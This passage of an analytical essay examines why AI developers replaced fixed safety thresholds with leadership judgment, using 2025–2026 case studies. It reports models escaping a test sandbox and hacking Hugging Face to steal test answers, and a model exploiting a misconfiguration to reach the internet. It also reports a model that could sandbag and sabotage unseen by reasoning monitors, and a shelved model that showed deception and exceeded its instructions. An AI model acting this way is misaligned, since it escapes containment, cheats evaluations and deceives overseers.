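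Legal exposure explains xAI's change better than weak tests or competition. The looser trigger and wider consequence are what we would expect if weak tests were the reason, but counting answered questions had not become any harder. xAI also had no competitive reason to drop thresholds that were so easy to meet. An unconditional number is the easiest kind of promise for a prosecutor to check, and the complaint against OpenAI in February had shown that watchdogs were reading these documents closely. SpaceX was also selling shares to the public that month, and lawyers tend to go through a company's public promises during a share sale.

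xAI already knew about SB 53 when it published the marks in December. It wrote in the same document that its framework complied with the law, which took effect two days later. Fear of enforcement should have mattered most then, so it can explain the change only if the company became more cautious over the next six months. xAI may instead have adopted the structure of the EU's Code of Practice, since it cites the Code and uses many of its terms. But the Code asks for measurable tiers, so following it would not by itself explain why the numbers disappeared.

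Meta's current text fits the first explanation better. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explains that the science of evaluation is young and that the company has no fixed set of tests for every model. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level. According to METR, Microsoft gave much the same reason for preferring descriptions to numbers. Microsoft also had no long record of preset tests to abandon.

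Meta also made its threshold easier to reach. The threshold in its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. The new threshold is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that gives an attacker the same help as a rival's model does not uniquely enable anything, but it could still contribute substantially. A company that wanted to use its competitors as an excuse would have kept the old wording. Meta also added loss of control to the risks the framework covers.

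The change in what Meta says it will do when a model reaches the critical level is harder to classify. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" and apply a list of measures if a model reached that level and Meta could not reduce the risk. The matching sentence in the new version mentions only the measures. This is less direct, but Meta writes elsewhere that it would develop or deploy such a model once it has put safeguards in place and validated them, which still implies waiting. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous", which is a fair description of the threshold itself.

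Outside reviewers do not seem to treat fixed numbers as a sign of better risk management. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and gave xAI a failing grade, moving it down from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, which gave up preset tests in 2024, came first again.

### How many separate cases there are

Five developers are a very small sample, and they did not act independently. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, had developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, and Anthropic wanted others to copy its version. xAI's June 2026 compliance framework has several of the same headings, in nearly the same order, as the compliance document OpenAI published a month earlier, and a very similar sentence about judging all the evidence. Both companies may have been following the EU Code rather than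 each other, but in either case xAI's similar wording adds no independent evidence about why developers prefer judgment.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n cases have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With five developers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5/3, or fewer than two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a pattern across all five companies would still be much weaker evidence than it looks.

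More companies would not solve another problem, which is that the causes can multiply each other. Suppose a company will drop its promise to delay if the expected loss from an unnecessary pause exceeds $10 billion. There is a 50% chance that its tests have raised a false alarm, the safeguard would take 24 months to build, and rivals would cost it $1 billion for each month of waiting. The expected loss is

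0.5 × 24 × $1 billion = $12 billion

so the company drops the promise. If better tests had halved the chance of a false alarm, the loss would have been $6 billion and the promise would have survived. The same is true if the safeguard had taken half as long, or if competition had been half as costly. Each of the three causes was decisive, and it makes no sense to ask what share of the decision belongs to each.

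To tell the explanations apart, we would need to compare this company with one that faced the same weak tests and difficult safeguards but had no serious rivals, and no frontier developer is in that position.

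## Whether judgment was used for caution or for convenience

Company leaders have also had to decide what to do when the evidence about a model was unclear. Leaders who turned to judgment because tests were weak would be expected to add safeguards when in doubt, even when that was costly, while leaders with a commercial motive would be expected to favour release.

A purely commercial company would sometimes be cautious too, because an accident can cost it more than a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of delay costs $20 million and a serious accident would cost $10 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and lost investment. A delay then pays for itself if

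$20 million × days of delay < $10 billion × reduction in the chance of an accident

A delay of 27 days costs $540 million, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than 5.4 percentage points. A two-year delay costs $14.6 billion, which is more than the accident would cost, so it is not worthwhile even if it is certain to prevent the accident. A short delay is therefore consistent with either caution or commercial interest, but commercial interest would not easily explain a long one.

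### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had expected this since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged to be below the threshold for those safeguards. It planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold too.

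The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, and classifiers that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and to block some harmless requests. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the standard in place while its best model still did not require it. So when the doubt arose, Anthropic did not have to choose between launching the model and waiting for the safeguards.

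The October 2024 rule, which made ASL-3 the default in doubtful cases, also contributed to the decision. Anthropic would have struggled to argue that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a report in *Time* that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Leaders who wanted to leave the safeguards off would have had to defend that choice against their own evaluators' findings.

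We would expect this caution if developers moved away from fixed thresholds because their tests were weak. But it is not strong evidence for that explanation, because a company acting on commercial motives could have been just as cautious without serious harm to its business. The legal explanation does little to account for the caution, since California had not yet passed SB 53.

Two other decisions from the same month make it less clear that Anthropic was using its judgment for caution. It had just made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need protections beyond ASL-3, which Anthropic did not have. So Anthropic reported doubt, and acted on it, only for the threshold whose safeguards were ready. Its findings may have been correct, since Opus 4 was the first of its models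 to come near even the lower threshold. But a company with a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a burdensome threshold would have reached the same findings.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations that would use the model to secure important software. The first partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google and Microsoft.

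In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Such safeguards are hard to build because the same skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found restricting release reasonable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he called the security risks credible and thought it worth giving trusted teams extra time.

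No capability threshold required any of this. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks earlier, and it wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from that policy's requirements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* wrote that either the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model, or Anthropic was explaining that the danger was a specific one the policy was not meant to cover. Both readings can be right. The company's leaders saw a danger that their written thresholds did not cover and acted on it, but the policy would not have stopped them from releasing the model.

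On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. Their shared system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners. The public had waited 63 days for a version with safeguards.

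The Mythos case is better evidence of caution than the Opus 4 case, because Anthropic gave up sales of its best model without having promised to. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. With that lead, Anthropic could wait nine weeks without falling behind, and it could still use the model itself while restricting customers' access.

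The case also weakens one argument for dropping the promise to delay. Anthropic built safeguards it judged adequate in about two months. If its policy had still covered cyber operations and required it to wait for such safeguards, it could have complied. The restriction may also have had a legal motive, because Anthropic's separate compliance framework did cover cyberattacks, and the statement in the system card concerned only the voluntary policy.

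### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI faced a harder decision after two of its models attacked another company during a test of their cybersecurity skills. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Fortune reported that the models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only a week after it happened.

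Critics said the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model meets the cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model very much appeared to have met the threshold, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading of the text the models would meet it, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also thought this could be disputed, because the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models had used,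 such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) partly answered the question on 7 August. It stated that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, but it did not name the unreleased model. OpenAI later deactivated that model and in September described Astra as the first it had designated Critical.

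The company also said that its usual production safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would probably have prevented the incident. That is relevant to how dangerous Sol was to the public, but it doesn't address the critics' question about what the models could do without those safeguards.

OpenAI's assessment of Sol may have been right, because Sol did not act alone and later tests of Astra showed a large gap between the two models. Its assessment of the unreleased model is harder to excuse. In August, OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical because it could not rule that out. Had it applied the same standard in July, it would have had to explain how it could rule out Critical for the unreleased model, which had just helped to break into five organisations' systems.

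OpenAI's silence fits both the commercial and the legal explanations. A Critical finding for Sol would have threatened a product already on sale. For either model, it would also have meant that OpenAI should have halted further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and a prosecutor could have used that against the company once California was investigating. OpenAI did act cautiously, but it avoided the finding that would have made caution compulsory. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

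### Astra, from doubt to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI initially concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day. The conclusion was based on the size of the advance shown by internal tests and expert assessments over the previous few days. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

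On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

It is unclear how much the Astra finding contributed to the pause. OpenAI named both the finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it described the two-week pause as following the incident, but in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The stricter rules for Astra clearly followed from the finding of 7 August, but the pause may well have happened without it.

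OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Two days later it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing its doubts.

This order matters because of the duty to halt. By the time OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, it had already specified the safeguards and resumed its largest run, so the formal finding caused no further halt. OpenAI had announced the doubt publicly three weeks earlier and had started introducing stricter controls at once, which a company hiding a crossing would not have done. This weighs against the suggestion that it delayed the declaration until it would no longer have to halt.

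OpenAI has described the cost mostly in words rather than figures. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A spokesperson said that Astra was a few weeks late because everything had stopped after the incident and because the company had taken extra time over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate excludes the pause and the new safeguards.

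The monitoring may prove more expensive than the delay because it is ongoing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not bill customers for it. At release, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools. If OpenAI spent $1 billion a year running models under such monitoring, the overhead of about 20% would add about $200 million a year.

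OpenAI also had revenue at stake. It regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of income, yet it at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A week after the release, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so strong that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Its rivals Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

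OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident and run without production safeguards, Sol tried to get into systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

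But OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness in one of its main safeguards, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

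OpenAI therefore applied more safeguards because it was unsure about Astra's hacking ability, but released the model despite being unsure whether monitors would always catch it. The hacking concern fell under a written threshold that imposed a duty on the company. The monitoring concern fell under the general question of whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk, on which its leadership makes the final decision. This is some evidence that a written threshold still influenced the company, even though people had to interpret it.

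Weak tests explain the response of 7 August well. Competition may explain why the wait was short, but not why OpenAI announced the problem before it had to. The safeguards were hard to build but within the company's reach, so the argument about undeliverable safeguards predicts roughly what happened. SB 53 was in force, so legal exposure may have encouraged caution here. Legal exposure can give a company a reason to write vague promises beforehand and also a reason to keep whatever promises remain.

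Other pressures pushed in the same direction. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reported that recent incidents at several AI companies had led members of Congress to push for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment to determine how long such efforts would last.

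### A threshold applied as written

OpenAI settled whether Astra met the threshold by having the model do what the threshold describes. Astra first got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on it, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

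OpenAI did not need a comparison group to test for the Critical cyber threshold, because that threshold depends on what the model can do by itself. The threshold for biological weapons depends on uplift, so testers have to choose a baseline and recruit participants. They also can't let a novice build a real biological weapon to see whether a model helps, whereas cyber testers can legally and safely attack copies of real software on their own machines.

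A developer can apply some fixed thresholds much as it wrote them, even years later. OpenAI set the basic terms of its cyber thresholds before any model came close to them. When one did, the evidence was strong enough that the company declared a threshold crossed, against its short-term interest. This weakens the claim that thresholds in general became impossible to apply. The complaint about weak tests remains strong for biology and automated research, the areas on which Anthropic mostly based it.

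The wording still left room for judgment. OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. The threshold was fixed but not test-linked, and OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence as a whole, not from a number. Clear wording did not guarantee agreement either, since the same two sentences had led to a dispute in July. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had looked for a demonstration under controlled conditions and had the safeguards ready when it found one.

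### September's pause and a model that stayed unreleased

OpenAI stopped frontier training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to the same day. This time, no test result or threshold was involved. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

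Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training, and resumed training on 1 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

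A capability threshold would not have produced this pause, which was caused by a badly configured network and a model that exploited it. OpenAI relied on judgment alone when it stopped for 11 days in a situation that the rules of 2023 did not clearly cover. But an important weakness of relying on incidents is that work stops only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed, whereas a threshold is meant to stop it beforehand. OpenAI had taken a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

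During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

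This is the best example of judgment working as its defenders say it should. The company had already released one model at the Critical level, so crossing that threshold again would not have ruled out a release. Its leaders gave up a nearly finished product because they objected to how it behaved. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows where "the bar" was, so outsiders cannot check whether an equally troubling model would fail to meet it next time. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

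OpenAI did not have to wait long for a replacement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor.

### The missing long delay

Anthropic's decision on 30 November to hold back its next models for at least six weeks belongs with these cases, although that delay has not ended.

| Decision | What prompted it | Were the safeguards ready? | How long the wait lasted |
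|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a crossing | Yes | No wait for safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A large jump in cyber ability | No | 63 days until a guarded model of the same class |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out a crossing | Partly | 27 days from warning to release |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | A model gained internet access | No | 11 days |
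| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised behaviour | No | Never released; a successor followed in about seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Safety and security measures had to catch up | No | At least six weeks planned |

In all six cases, the company chose more caution than it strictly had to. This counts against the view that judgment was only a cover for releasing models faster. The sceptical explanation for Opus 4, that precaution is easy when the safeguards already exist, does not apply to Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra.

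But every completed wait was short. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, models' time horizons would grow by about 23% in 27 days and by about 63% in 63 days. A developer can recover from falling that far behind, but in a year time horizons would grow about 17-fold. The companies gave up sales, computing power and some of their lead by being cautious in these cases, but none of them risked its place at the frontier.

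The 27 days are also an imperfect measure of Astra's delay. OpenAI never published the date it would otherwise have released the model. The figure includes some August testing that would have happened anyway, and it omits the part of the pause after Hugging Face that came before 7 August.

The public record contains no case in which a frontier developer withheld a new level of capability for six months or more on its leaders' judgment alone. The closest case is the unrestricted form of Anthropic's Mythos models, which was still limited to approved organisations eight months after the first announcement. But since June the company has been able to sell a version with safeguards to everyone else, so it has not had to give up most of the market. OpenAI permanently deactivated the unreleased model from the Hugging Face incident, but it has not said whether it ever planned to sell that model.

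A company could have shelved a model for a year without telling anyone, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than a documented refusal to wait. It is also possible that no long delay was needed, because the safeguards these models required took only weeks to build. Leaders have not yet publicly faced a choice in which the evidence was doubtful, the safeguard was years away and a rival was close behind. That is the situation for which Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.
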